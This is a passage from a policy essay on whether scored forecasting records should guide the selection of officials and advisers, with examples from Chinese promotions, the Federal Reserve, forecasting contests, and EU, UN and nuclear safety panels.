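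Career incentives do seem to have affected how officials governed. Dutronc-Postel and Zhuang (2022) compared prefecture officials who had few rivals for promotion, and so a better chance of it, with officials who had many. Those with few rivals took more land from farmers and relied more on property development. Construction and GDP grew faster, but investment in education, public transport and health was lower, and some of the new districts became "ghost cities". (Growth records can also be false, a problem that Ni and Jiang (2024), in *Career Incentives and GDP Falsification*, studied in 287 cities.)

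Even officials with similar incentives pursued different aims. Persson and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *The Limits of Career Concerns in Federalism*, found that provincial Party secretaries who had risen within their own province spent a larger share of the budget on education and health, and less on construction, than secretaries who had made their careers elsewhere. Anyone who ranked them all by GDP would mistake this difference in aims for a difference in ability.

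These studies mostly examine who gets promoted and how officials behave when they hope for promotion. They don't show whether officials with strong growth records governed better in their next posts, which is what a government selecting by results would most want to know. That would be hard to establish, because the Party decides where to send officials and may give the most capable ones the most difficult provinces.

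### Forecasting records at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, is a closer parallel to a technology regulator. Its policymakers set interest rates based on forecasts, many of which they make in public.

In July 2013, the *Wall Street Journal* scored more than 700 predictions that 14 Fed policymakers had made in speeches and testimony since 2009 (Hilsenrath and Peterson, 2013). It gave each prediction about growth, jobs or inflation a score from −1 (far off) to 1 (nearly perfect). Janet Yellen, then the vice chair, had the highest average at 0.52, followed by William Dudley of the New York Fed at 0.45. Charles Plosser of the Philadelphia Fed had the lowest at −0.01. That October, President Obama nominated Yellen to lead the Fed.

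There is little sign that she got the job for her forecasts. In May, before the scores came out, 29 of 38 economists in a *Journal* survey expected her to be chosen. Investors worried mainly about her aims, because they thought she might put employment ahead of controlling inflation.

The scores were also crude. Most of the statements included no probabilities, so a proper scoring rule could not be used, and some officials had described high inflation as a risk rather than predicting it. *The Dangers Of Using Pseudo Research To Assess FOMC Forecast Accuracy* adds that growth is harder to predict than inflation or employment, and that officials with fewer growth forecasts tended to score better. It also objects to scoring the three separately, since policymakers forecast them jointly.

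A more serious problem is that all the predictions came from one period of slow growth and low inflation. James Hamilton, an economist who reviewed the analysis, warned that the same people might not be the best forecasters when growth was strong and inflation was rising.

Yellen's later experience fits his warning. In 2021, as Treasury secretary, she called the risk of inflation small, and inflation then reached its highest level in 40 years, according to CBS News' *Yellen admits she was "wrong" about inflation in 2021*. Axios' *Yellen* (2022) quotes her acknowledging the error and explaining that large, unanticipated shocks had raised energy and food prices. One error, which other federal officials also made, doesn't invalidate a good earlier record. But a president who had chosen her in 2013 for her accuracy on inflation would have been relying on a record that included no period of high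 inflation.

Policymakers who forecast well also disagreed about what the Fed should do. Dudley thought the Fed had been too optimistic about growth and had therefore provided too little stimulus. Richard Fisher of the Dallas Fed, another high scorer, took slow growth as evidence that easy money wasn't working and that the economy needed less of it. A president choosing among the high scorers could have ended up with either policy. Hilsenrath and Peterson also mention Arthur Burns, who was known for his skill as a forecaster and led the Fed during the high inflation of the 1970s.

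#### Chairs with poor forecasts

A poor forecasting record did not stop Alan Greenspan from becoming chairman of the Federal Reserve in 1987 and holding the job for more than 18 years. When he came before the Senate, Senator William Proxmire had compared his forecasts as President Ford's chief economist with those of his successors. Credit Writedowns' *Greenspan’s Silver Anniversary* (2012) reports that Greenspan's interest-rate forecasts had the largest errors of any in 11 years. Proxmire told him that he "broke all records for the entire period in error". For example, Greenspan had predicted a Treasury bill rate of 4.4% for 1978, and it was 9.8%.

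Kevin Warsh, a Fed governor during the financial crisis, wrongly feared that low interest rates and large deficits would soon cause high inflation, according to To Vima. His hearing in April 2026 was mostly about the Fed's independence and the politics of his nomination, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Kevin Warsh’s Confirmation Hearing Revealed About the Future of the Fed* (2026). Venema's *Kevin Warsh Fed Chair Nomination* (2026) reports that the Senate confirmed him on 13 May.

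These cases show that the people who choose Fed chairs give forecasting little weight. They can't show whether that is a mistake, because nobody knows how a better forecaster would have run the Fed in the same years.

#### The records the Fed keeps back

Fed policymakers regularly submit numerical forecasts, which give the Fed much better data than newspapers can extract from speeches. *Evaluating the economic forecasts of FOMC members* (Sheng, 2015) found that the forecasts from 1992 to 2003 contained considerable information about growth that commercial forecasters lacked. But according to *The Forecasts of Individual FOMC Members* (Marquez and Kalfa, 2021), the Fed waits five years before releasing individual forecasts and ten before attaching names, so senators can't check a candidate's recent record.

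Even with names attached, these records would be hard to interpret. Since 2007, each policymaker has had to forecast what would happen under the policy they consider appropriate. If someone predicts 2% inflation on the assumption that interest rates will rise, and the committee then keeps them low, inflation of 4% doesn't prove the forecast wrong. The same problem would affect a regulator who predicted few accidents under safety rules that her government then rejected.

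Part of a policymaker's record may also be due to their institution. Marquez and Kalfa found that between 1992 and 2007, inflation forecasts from the St. Louis and Minneapolis Feds were about a quarter of a percentage point higher than those from the Fed's board in Washington, after adjusting for differences such as the forecast horizon and whether the forecaster had a PhD. Someone who moves from one of these banks to a new job leaves behind the staff and models that shaped those forecasts.

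### Recruiting through contests

The investment company Bridgewater Associates uses forecasting records more directly, by recruiting through contests on Metaculus. It reviewed the results of the 2024 contest together with entrants' résumés, according to Metaculus' *Bridgewater Forecasting Contest 2024*. The 2026 contest offered $30,000 in prizes and, subject to interviews, possible jobs or internships. Metaculus' *Bridgewater Contest* says that "multiple offers were made" to top forecasters after the previous round.

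An earlier contest on Metaculus had 50 questions. If skill accounts for 2% of the variation in scores on a single question, a 50-question record has a reliability of only about 0.5, so Bridgewater has good reason to interview people too. Bridgewater's *Submit Your Forecast* describes another contest, in which the firm's researchers also judge entrants' reasoning and the best entrants go on to further stages.

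The job offers show that two companies with money at stake think a forecasting record is worth considering when they hire. Neither company reports on its contest pages whether the recruits did better than people hired in the usual way. A large employer could easily make that comparison, and it would be much more useful to a government than the number of offers.

### Testing how people decide

A government could also test how candidates make decisions, and then it would not have to separate their results from their circumstances. *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020) reviews tests of how well people follow the principles of rational choice. Some tasks check whether people choose differently when the same options are worded as gains or as losses. Others compare how confident people are in their answers with how many they get right.

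In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence*, Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues gave paper-and-pencil tests of this kind to people at age 19 and again 11 years later to see how well the measures held up. The ability also seems to involve more than intelligence, since *Decision-Making Competence* reports emerging evidence that motivation plays a part.

These tests measure some of the same skills as forecasting. A person who is overconfident on the test will probably be overconfident about future events, and someone whose probabilities contradict one another will lose points under any proper scoring rule. The two kinds of score are probably related, but how closely is not well established. Resisting a misleading description of the options is also useful to a director, but a Brier score doesn't measure it directly.

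The tests also leave out much of the job. They measure whether people's choices are consistent with their aims and beliefs, so a director could pass while caring far too little about the people who live near a chemical plant. A written test doesn't measure how someone negotiates with a company that threatens to close its factory.

### Scored advisers and scored rulers

The case for scored advisers is that an agency selects them for the task it tested them on and can keep checking their accuracy. If it picks the wrong person, the other advisers' estimates limit the damage. A government can learn much less from a forecasting record about how well someone would do in charge, because that is a different job.

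A rough calculation shows how much weaker the prediction could be. Suppose a person's record has a correlation of 0.65 with their later accuracy, as in the Good Judgment Project, and that accuracy has a correlation of 0.3 with governing well. The 0.3 is a guess. If the record is informative about governing only through accuracy, its correlation with governing well is

0.65 × 0.3 ≈ 0.2

The best record among ten candidates is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average. The candidate with that record would be about 1 standard deviation more accurate than average as a government adviser, but only 0.3 standard deviations better than average as a director. If the correlation between accuracy and governing well were negative, as it was between selling and managing, the government would get a worse director this way than by choosing at random.

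Forecasting is also one of the easier parts of the job to delegate. A director who estimates accident rates poorly can consult people who do it well, as long as she recognises her weakness. She can't delegate the choice of how much risk the public should bear, and no score can determine who is entitled to make it.

The best evidence about a candidate for director is her record in a similar post, adjusted for circumstances as Benson and colleagues adjusted managers' results for the teams they took over. A government with several regional inspectorates could compare accident rates at the same plants before and after directors moved, and base promotions partly on the results. It would need many plants and several moves to learn much. For an agency that oversees a handful of advanced AI models or high-security laboratories, there may be no similar post from which to promote a director.

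## How people behave when a record decides who is chosen

A government that promotes directors for low accident rates gives them a reason to lower the reported rate by any means available, not only by preventing accidents. Forecasters competing for a post face similar temptations. A proper scoring rule keeps forecasters honest if they want a good average score, but it may not when only the top scorer gets the post, because finishing second is then no better than finishing last.

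### When only first place counts

Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely and expects her only rival to say 80%. If she reports 70%, she will beat him only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 30% chance of winning. Reporting 81% raises that chance to 70%, because she will then win if the event happens, and it worsens her expected Brier score only from 0.21 to 0.22.

Adding questions and rivals doesn't remove the temptation. Suppose there are 20 independent questions, each event has a 70% chance of happening, ten equally good rivals report 70% every time, and the organisers break ties by lot.

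| She reports | Chance of finishing first | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9% | 0.210 |
| 74% | 42% | 0.212 |
| 80% | 25% | 0.220 |
| 90% | 12% | 0.250 |

A forecaster who gives her honest forecast ties with all her rivals, and a random draw decides who is chosen. If she says 74% instead, she wins outright whenever at least 15 of the 20 events happen. She would usually gain less against real rivals, who would not all give the same forecast, but even an absurd forecast of 90% gives her a better chance than her honest one.

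The number of places matters a great deal. By saying 74%, she comes first 42% of the time and last the other 58%. If the agency were taking five of the eleven contestants, candour would give her a 45% chance, and she would have no reason to exaggerate. An agency that admits a broad group will therefore get more honest forecasts than one that appoints the winner. (Aldous's paradox, that the winner of a large contest is seldom the best forecaster, is another reason to do so.)

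Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed the general case of forecasters who care partly about their score and partly about beating someone else. Such forecasters usually do best by reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 100% than they believe, so people who are privately well calibrated look overconfident. An agency can correct for this if it knows how much each person is exaggerating, but that depends on how much they want to win, which the agency would have to guess.

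In practice, people do choose forecasts to improve their chance of winning. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2017 contest to predict the results of a college basketball tournament, held on Kaggle, a site where companies recruit data scientists. The winner, Andrew Landgraf, said he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely entries. He then searched for the entry with the best chance of a prize.

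When the forecast is a quantity, a contestant may gain by moving only slightly away from their best estimate. Suppose three advisers compete to give the closest forecast, and all think next year's number of accidents is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. If they all say 50, each wins a third of the time. If one says 49 instead, that adviser wins nearly half the time, but saying 0 would win only about a quarter of the time.

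The group's forecast may still be accurate when individuals exaggerate. The plain average of many honest forecasts tends to be too cautious, and Witkowski and colleagues cite a theoretical study in which averaging exaggerated forecasts gave a more accurate result. Exaggeration does more damage to selection, because the agency can no longer tell a confident expert from a gambler. The agency could also compound the exaggeration by extremizing forecasts that people have already exaggerated.

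### A prize by lottery

A better rule for picking the winner cannot solve the problem unless it uses chance. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no rule that picks a single winner from the forecasts and outcomes alone can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule has a limited number of possible results, while a forecaster can report any of infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

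Their solution is a lottery in which accurate forecasters get better odds. With n contestants and one question, each person's chance of winning the prize is

1/n + (1/n) × (her score − average score of the others)

where a score is 1 minus the simple Brier score, so higher is better. Suppose three people give an event 60%, 70% and 90%, and it happens. Their scores are 0.84, 0.91 and 0.99, and their chances of the prize are 30%, 33% and 37%. A forecaster can't affect the others' scores, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and a proper scoring rule makes honesty the way to do that.

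This rule keeps people honest, but it leaves much of the result to luck. With n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so the best of 300 would win less than 1% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, for two forecasters and one question, no other rule that keeps people honest picks the better forecaster more often, under mild conditions.

They also propose a version for many questions, which runs one lottery per question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most. This keeps people honest if the questions are independent, and with enough questions the best forecaster is almost certain to win. But "enough" can be an enormous number. On plain Brier scores, the perfect forecaster in MacKay's example has an 84% chance of beating someone who is always ten percentage points off over 100 questions. In the lotteries, she wins each question with a probability of only

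½ + ½ × 0.01 = 50.5%

so she would need about 10,000 questions to have the same 84% chance of the prize. An agency with a hundred questions would do better to pay everyone a little for accuracy and admit a broad group. Organisers rarely pay this way outside laboratories, partly because many small payments are a nuisance and a single large prize attracts more attention.

### Easy questions, copied answers and secrets

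People who can choose their questions can improve their scores without forecasting any better. Suppose two advisers both know the true probabilities. One answers questions about events with a 5% chance and can expect a Brier score of about 0.05. The other answers questions about events with a 40% chance and can expect a worse score, 0.24. A similar effect may have helped the Federal Reserve officials who said little about growth.

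Standardised scores remove most of this advantage. A stricter remedy is to require everyone to answer every question in a fixed set before any outcome is known. Paid workers in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition had more consistent scores, which is some evidence for making people answer many questions. But a fixed set doesn't prevent exaggeration. The basketball contest used one, requiring every contestant to forecast every possible pairing of teams.

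Copying the crowd is harder to object to, because someone who adopts the average forecast in the belief that it will be more accurate than her own is reporting what she believes. She will build a good record, but an agency that hires her gains no information beyond the average it already had. The agency can avoid this by collecting forecasts before showing anyone the average, or by using Budescu and Chen's contribution scores, which give exactly zero to a person who always repeats the average of the others. Intersubjective scoring makes the problem worse because it measures closeness to the crowd.

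Competition also gives people a reason to withhold useful information, and the lottery doesn't remove that reason. In a three-person contest, a tip that improves a rival's score by 0.2 lowers the tipster's chance of winning by about three percentage points. She will be honest with the organisers but has no reason to help her colleagues. Lichtendahl and Winkler propose joint scoring rules, based on forecasters sharing business, that encourage cooperation while keeping honest reporting the best strategy. Members of the Good Judgment Project's elite teams shared news with each other, which suggests that able people will cooperate when they work as a group, though these members may have been more helpful to begin with.

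### Forecasters with a reputation to protect

Most advisers aren't in a formal contest, but they do want clients to think them well informed. *The strategy of professional forecasting* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) shows why this motive may not make them as accurate as possible.

Suppose everyone expects 20 laboratory accidents next year, but an adviser has private evidence pointing to 40. She trusts the two figures equally, so her best estimate is 30. If she says 30 and the agency assumes she is honest, it will infer that her evidence pointed to 40. She expects about 30 accidents, so her evidence will probably look wrong by ten. If she says 25, the agency will infer that her evidence pointed to 30, the number she expects. She can therefore look better informed by saying 25, even though her best estimate is 30.

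An agency that understood this would stop taking her figures at face value. In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, an adviser can then credibly communicate that the number will be higher than people expect, but not how much higher. They conclude that wanting to be seen as good forecasters "turns them into poor forecasters". A regulator that has to compare a risk with a threshold would lose the information it needs most, which is how much higher the number will be.

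Forecasters therefore move towards the consensus when they care about their reputation, and away from it when they are competing in a contest. Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2013), in *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies*, estimated which effect was stronger in 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The economists' private information was good enough to justify a weight of about 0.13, with the rest going to public information, but they gave it about 0.27. This fits the contest theory, though overconfidence alone would have produced the same figures.

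Marinovic and colleagues cite studies of professional analysts that found more herding among the less experienced, under greater uncertainty and in longer-range forecasts. Uncertainty and long horizons are normal in technology risk, so technology advisers may herd too. They also cite evidence that optimistic stock analysts had more successful careers than equally accurate pessimists. A safety adviser who hopes to work in the industry later may likewise expect optimism to help their career.

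Anonymity could remove both pressures. The Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia identifies the members of its Survey of Professional Forecasters only by code numbers, so it can keep their records without exposing them to publicity. However, Marinovic and colleagues found that these anonymous forecasts were more spread out than *Business Week*'s, and people in the industry told them that forecasters often submit the same numbers to anonymous and named surveys. These findings give little support for anonymity, although it might work better where advisers have no published forecast to reuse.

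### Voters and disaster spending

Voters also score officials at elections, but more crudely. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in US counties with presidential election results from 1988 to 2004. It separates spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood protection.

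Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending. If that spending rose from $1 to $10 per person in a county, the party could expect to gain about 0.77 percentage points there, or one extra vote for roughly every $27,000 spent. Spending on preparedness had no detectable effect on the vote.

Yet preparedness was a bargain. Healy and Malhotra estimate that spending 1% more on it, or about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next election cycle by 0.105%, or about $49.4 million. This is a return of

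49.4 / 6.7 ≈ $7.37 per dollar

The return rises to about $15 when it includes damage avoided in later years, after allowing for interest and for the projects wearing out. These are averages, so the next project would be worth less if the government had already chosen the most urgent ones. It would have to be worth far less to justify the government's shift away from preparedness. In the three years before the 1988 election, the government spent 28 cents on preparedness for every dollar of relief, and by 2004 it was spending 5 cents.

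Disaster preparation projects won no votes even when they started and finished within a single presidential term. So delay alone doesn't seem to explain why voters don't reward preparation, though a president who builds a levee may be out of office before the flood. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that people can't see the damage a disaster would have done without the preparations.

*The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (Gilens, Mendelberg and Short, 2024) disputes the idea that voters don't want prevention. In the paper's national surveys, large majorities supported spending more on prevention, preferred it to relief and rewarded hypothetical candidates more for it. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures. The researchers think voters may not hear about preparedness, because the news covers relief but not a new drainage system. Voters could therefore support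 prevention when a survey or ballot measure describes it, yet not reward it in an ordinary election, when they usually don't know about the spending. If the researchers are right, an official who publicised her precautions might get some credit for them.

### Results that officials report themselves

Chinese mayors could improve their records by changing the numbers they reported. *The limits of meritocracy* (Suárez Serrato, Wang and Zhang, 2019) examines how provincial governments used mayors' performance under the One Child Policy to decide whom to promote. Mayors reported their own cities' rates of natural increase (births minus deaths). Reporting a rate lower by one per 1,000 people raised a mayor's chance of promotion by 13%.

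The researchers then estimated from census data what had really happened. Mayors who had actually done better at limiting births were no more likely to be promoted, so as a test of ability the system worked about as well as picking names at random. Suárez Serrato and colleagues think the provincial governments sincerely wanted to find able people. They gave the birth figures more weight in provinces where these were a better guide to ability, but underestimated how much mayors were misreporting. (Ability here meant skill at enforcing a coercive policy, which is a reminder that a record can only be as good as the goal it measures.)

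When the central government ran population surveys that could expose false figures, mayors manipulated their reports less and put more effort into the policy itself. This is the best evidence for any of the remedies because it comes from officials whose careers were at stake, but these audits did not become strong enough to fix the promotion system.

A technology regulator could easily repeat the mistake. An ordinary director who keeps a third of her accidents out of the statistics could look like an excellent one. The agency would need someone outside her control to count the accidents.

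### When nothing happens

Accurate records can still favour the wrong people if disasters are rare. Suppose 100 directors can each spend $1 million a year on a precaution that cuts the yearly chance of a $200 million disaster from 3% to 1%. The precaution prevents an average of $4 million in losses a year, four times what it costs. Fifty directors keep it and fifty drop it.

After four years, about 48 of the careful directors and 44 of the gamblers will have had no disaster. Each of these 44 will also have spent $4 million less. A ministry that promotes the ten cheapest directors with clean records will choose ten gamblers. A clean record by itself says little about who took the precaution, since it favours a careful director over a gambler by only

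0.99⁴ / 0.97⁴ ≈ 1.09 to 1

If the ministry goes on promoting people this way, ambitious directors will notice which kind of colleague gets ahead.

Advisers face a related problem when someone acts on their warnings. Suppose an adviser correctly gives an accident a 30% chance, and the agency responds with safeguards that reduce the chance to 3%. Her expected Brier score is now 0.10, while a colleague who dismissed the danger and said 3% from the start can expect 0.03. Lower scores are better, so her record suffers even though her warning was correct and useful.

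A person who both forecasts and decides can make her forecasts come true. An official who has predicted that a product will be on the market by June can approve it in May. An official who has predicted that no incidents will be reported can make them hard to report. An agency should therefore avoid scoring people on outcomes they control, or at least have someone else make the forecast.

### Judging the decision instead of the result

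The ministry could have caught the gamblers through process accountability, which makes people answer for their reasons and methods, whatever the outcome. A reviewer who compared the price of the precaution with the loss it prevented would have seen that dropping it was a mistake, even in the 44 cases where nothing went wrong. The reviewer would need a risk estimate from someone other than the director, who has an interest in understating it.

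The Good Judgment Project offers some support for scoring people's methods as well as their results. Forecasts based on comparable past cases did best there, though those questions may have been easier. Scoring people on how convincing their reasons sound is riskier, partly because officials can learn to write what reviewers like. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament rewarded persuasive arguments and ended with the two sides still far apart, so at least one side was arguing for badly wrong numbers.

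Before each important decision, the people involved could write down their estimate of the chance of serious harm under each option and the threshold at which they would act, and leave the record with another office. This would make it harder for them to claim falsely afterwards that they had foreseen the result. Tests of AI forecasters on past events have a similar problem, because the AI may already know what happened.

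Recording a forecast for each option also helps the adviser whose warning led to safeguards, because the agency can score her only on what she said would happen with the safeguards in place. But it gives advisers a new reason to exaggerate. An adviser who wants a reactor refused a licence can say that an accident is 90% likely if it goes ahead, and if the agency believes her and refuses, that forecast is never scored. The agency could reduce this temptation by occasionally choosing by lottery, but only where either choice would be acceptable. In other cases, it could have other forecasters estimate the same risks without seeing her forecast, and ask her to explain any large difference before it decides.

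## Using track records in technology governance

An agency can check its advisers' forecasts only if they make some. The main bodies that advise on AI and nuclear safety don't require forecasts from candidates, and their criteria for choosing members don't include past accuracy.

### How existing bodies choose their members

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, who can warn the European Commission's AI Office about dangerous models. The Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) required a PhD or equivalent experience and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. Candidates sent a CV, a statement of motivation and a declaration of interests, and could not work for an AI provider. The call lists forecasting AI capabilities and risks as relevant expertise, but a candidate could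 qualify by publishing research on forecasting even if no one had ever scored their own forecasts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) adds rules on nationality. Each EU country gets between one and three members if it has suitable applicants, and at least four fifths of the panel must come from the EU or three associated countries. Members serve renewable two-year terms, but the regulation sets no test for renewal. The first members took office on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. In October the panel held a special meeting on AI models escaping control and self-improving AI, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*.

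The UN describes its Independent International Scientific Panel on AI as an early-warning system, but the published selection criteria don't include whether an applicant's earlier warnings were right. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) lists the criteria as outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and a balance of regions and genders. The panel has 40 members with three-year terms, and no more than two may share a country or employer. Under the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*, applicants filled in a form and sent a CV of up to three pages. More than 2,600 people applied, according to the UN's *FAQ*.

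The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a much older panel, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which reviews the safety of reactor designs. The commission's *Request for Qualified Candidates for Appointment to the Advisory Committee* (2026) lists education and experience, skill in reactor safety, and the ability to solve complex technical problems and work with colleagues as criteria for the committee's one vacancy. Candidates also need a "distinguished record of achievement", meaning a distinguished career. Members serve renewable four-year terms. US law requires the committee to balance points of view, which would limit the commission's freedom to pick members by score.

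Accuracy may still count informally, because an engineer who is often wrong will probably have a worse reputation. Some of the other criteria also serve purposes that an accuracy score can't, such as excluding people who work for the companies under review.

The UN's choice of panel members has already caused a dispute. The General Assembly held a recorded vote on the appointments in February 2026 at the request of the United States, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The Philippine newspaper the Inquirer reports that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the panel, and said it would not cede authority over AI to international bodies. Public track records could help with the complaint about transparency, since anyone can check a score, but they would not address the objection to international authority.

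### Scored forecasts on emerging technology

In September 2024, RAND launched the RAND Forecasting Initiative, one of the largest recent programmes, hoping to make it the world's leading crowdsourced forecaster of US policy questions (RAND, 2024). RAND has since shut the platform down. Its archive records 200,901 forecasts by 3,433 people over seven seasons, with 298 scored questions on geopolitics, technology and policy.

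The archive also preserves the accuracy rankings, so a government could use them to look for advisers. The government would first have to find the forecasters, because the rankings show only usernames and the accounts no longer work. The average of about 59 forecasts per person suggests that many records are short.

The initiative also worked with Metaculus on getting forecasts to officials in time to be useful. In *Integrated Strategic Forecasting*, analysts break a broad policy question into specific ones that forecasters can answer. They brief officials when those officials are making plans, and rethink the breakdown when an outcome contradicts a key assumption. This is a sensible response to the experience of the US agencies, where good forecasts rarely reached decision-makers, but it still depends on officials wanting the briefings.

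#### AI and epidemics

Some of the most policy-relevant forecasts concern whether AI could help people cause an epidemic. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports forecasts from 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records in geopolitical tournaments. They estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, then gave new estimates for 13 scenarios about what AI could do, and for some scenarios with safeguards.

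| Scenario | Median expert's estimate for one year |
|---|---|
| No conditions | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and on orders for synthetic DNA | 0.4% |

The forecasters gave similar answers. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, lowering its chance from 1.25% to 0.4% would be worth $8.5 billion a year, which a regulator could compare with the cost of the safeguards. But the institute chose the 46 experts by field rather than accuracy, and nobody can score the estimates in the table until the year they describe arrives and their conditions are met.

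One of the conditions came true by early 2025, when AI matched the virologists. Taken at face value, the conditional forecasts imply that the median expert should then have raised the estimate for 2028 to about 1.5%. In a later survey of 77 experts and superforecasters, the median was still 0.3%. This suggests that an agency should ask its advisers again once a condition has come true, rather than assume that they will revise their forecasts as they said they would. The people and the wording differed a little between the surveys, so the result doesn't prove inconsistency.

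The later survey also offers a rare test of forecasts about a technology's contribution to harm. In 2025, the nonprofit Active Site ran a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks involved in making a virus. One group could use only the internet, and the other could also use AI models. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict how many novices would complete all three main tasks.

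| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians were in between. Everyone expected AI to help, but in this trial it made no significant difference. The superforecasters came closest, although the differences between the groups were not statistically significant. Of the 15 most accurate people, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of no virologists in the top 15 would be about 1.5%. But all 12 scored questions were about the same trial, so they provide much less evidence than 12 independent questions would.

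This result favours people with track records over specialists, whereas the AI benchmarks in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament favoured the specialists. Starting from a low estimate and adjusting cautiously worked well for the trial but poorly for the benchmarks, so an agency would do well to include both groups on its panel.

How accurately respondents predicted the trial's result had little connection with their views on epidemics. The 15 best forecasters gave a median probability of 0.18% for a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for all respondents. After learning the result, respondents who took a second survey lowered their median only from 0.3% to 0.2%.

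#### An automated risk dashboard

The Forecasting Research Institute has also begun to use AI systems to forecast catastrophes. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced a public dashboard in September and gives, for comparison, the estimates of the institute's human panel, which put the probability of an AI-related catastrophe at 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), several leading models do their own research and make new forecasts every week. They also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

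A regulator could use the dashboard to notice sudden changes that deserve attention, but has less reason to trust the level of the estimates, because the models have no track record on catastrophes. Weekly updates also make a forecast for 2050 look more precise than it can be.

### Four ways to use a record

Governments could give track records different amounts of power over their panels. The table lists four designs, from the least power to the most, with rough figures for what each would need.

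| Design | Data | Time before first use |
|---|---|---|
| Publish members' scored forecasts | About 50 questions that every member answers | One year |
| Weight a panel by performance | At least 15 seed questions, or about 50 forecasting questions | A few months with seed questions, one year with forecasts |
| Reserve seats for people with strong records | Two rounds of at least 50 questions, with several hundred contestants | Two years |
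| Make appointment or renewal depend on the record | Well over 100 varied questions per person | Three years or more |

#### Publishing the scores

The EU panel could start publishing scores with few changes. The European Commission already has to publish members' CVs and declarations of interests online, and could add their forecasting records. The UN panel could include forecasts in each annual report and score them in the next. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and a probability meets that description. Over a three-year term, governments would see how often the panel as a whole had been right. They can't currently learn this about any of these bodies.

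The main danger of publishing members' scores is that they will protect their reputations by staying close to the consensus or refusing to answer. The Institute for Progress notes that professional obligations sometimes prevent experts from giving their true opinion, and a public score would add to the pressure. Newspapers would rank the members, as the *Wall Street Journal* ranked Federal Reserve officials, even if most of the differences were due to luck. An agency could publish the panel's joint record from the start and put individuals into three broad bands after 50 questions. If this still deterred good candidates, the agency could instead show members their own scores in private.

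This design suits almost any advisory body, including those that deal with unprecedented risks, because very little depends on the scores. It also requires few resources. The Institute for Progress suggests that policymakers start by putting numbers in their memos and holding simple secret polls of their colleagues, both of which an office could do this week.

#### Weighting the panel

Performance weighting suits panels that estimate numbers, such as how often a valve fails, for use in a larger calculation. Nuclear regulators have used Cooke's weights this way, and a reactor committee could draw seed questions from unpublished test results.

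Weighting works less well when members know different things. The reactor committee's vacancy in 2026 was for someone who understood new coolants such as molten salt. If that person's overall score is average and the committee uses a single set of weights, better forecasters who know little about molten salt will outweigh the only specialist. The committee would need separate weights for each subject, and therefore far more questions to calculate them. Short records may also make the weights so unstable that two or three people decide the result.

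Giving some members of the EU panel more votes would also require changing the regulation, because the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert about a dangerous model only if a majority of its members agree. The panel could instead attach a weighted estimate to an alert it had adopted by an ordinary vote.

#### Reserving seats

Reserved seats would bring in people whom the present criteria tend to exclude. Most superforecasters have no "proven scientific impact" on AI, so they could not have joined the EU panel. But the European Commission sets the eligibility rules in a new call for candidates for each selection. It could reserve six of the 60 seats for people whose scored forecasts show expertise in forecasting AI, as long as it met the regulation's general requirements on expertise and nationality.

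The first term ends in mid-2028, so the Commission would have to open a contest early in 2027. It could ask several hundred people 50 questions, ask the best 40 another 50 questions, and interview those who stayed near the top to see how well they explain their estimates.

Replacing six of 60 specialists would sacrifice little expertise. If specialists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, it raises the expected squared error of the specialists' average by less than half a percent. The bigger risk is that the six newcomers have no influence, since 54 colleagues can outvote them. They would contribute more if the panel collected private estimates from everyone before each discussion. The design suits large panels that recruit through open calls, but not a committee with one vacancy and an urgent need for a coolant specialist.

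#### Appointment and renewal

A government could go further and refuse to renew members with poor records. Suppose the EU panel's members answer 40 questions in their first term, and the Commission does not renew the tenth with the worst scores. If skill accounts for 2% of the variation in scores on one question, as in the earlier examples, about one in 15 of the people it drops will have above-average skill. Experts on a selective panel are probably more alike in skill than contestants in an open tournament, so skill may account for less of the variation. If it accounts for only 0.5%, about one in five of the people dropped will have above-average skill.

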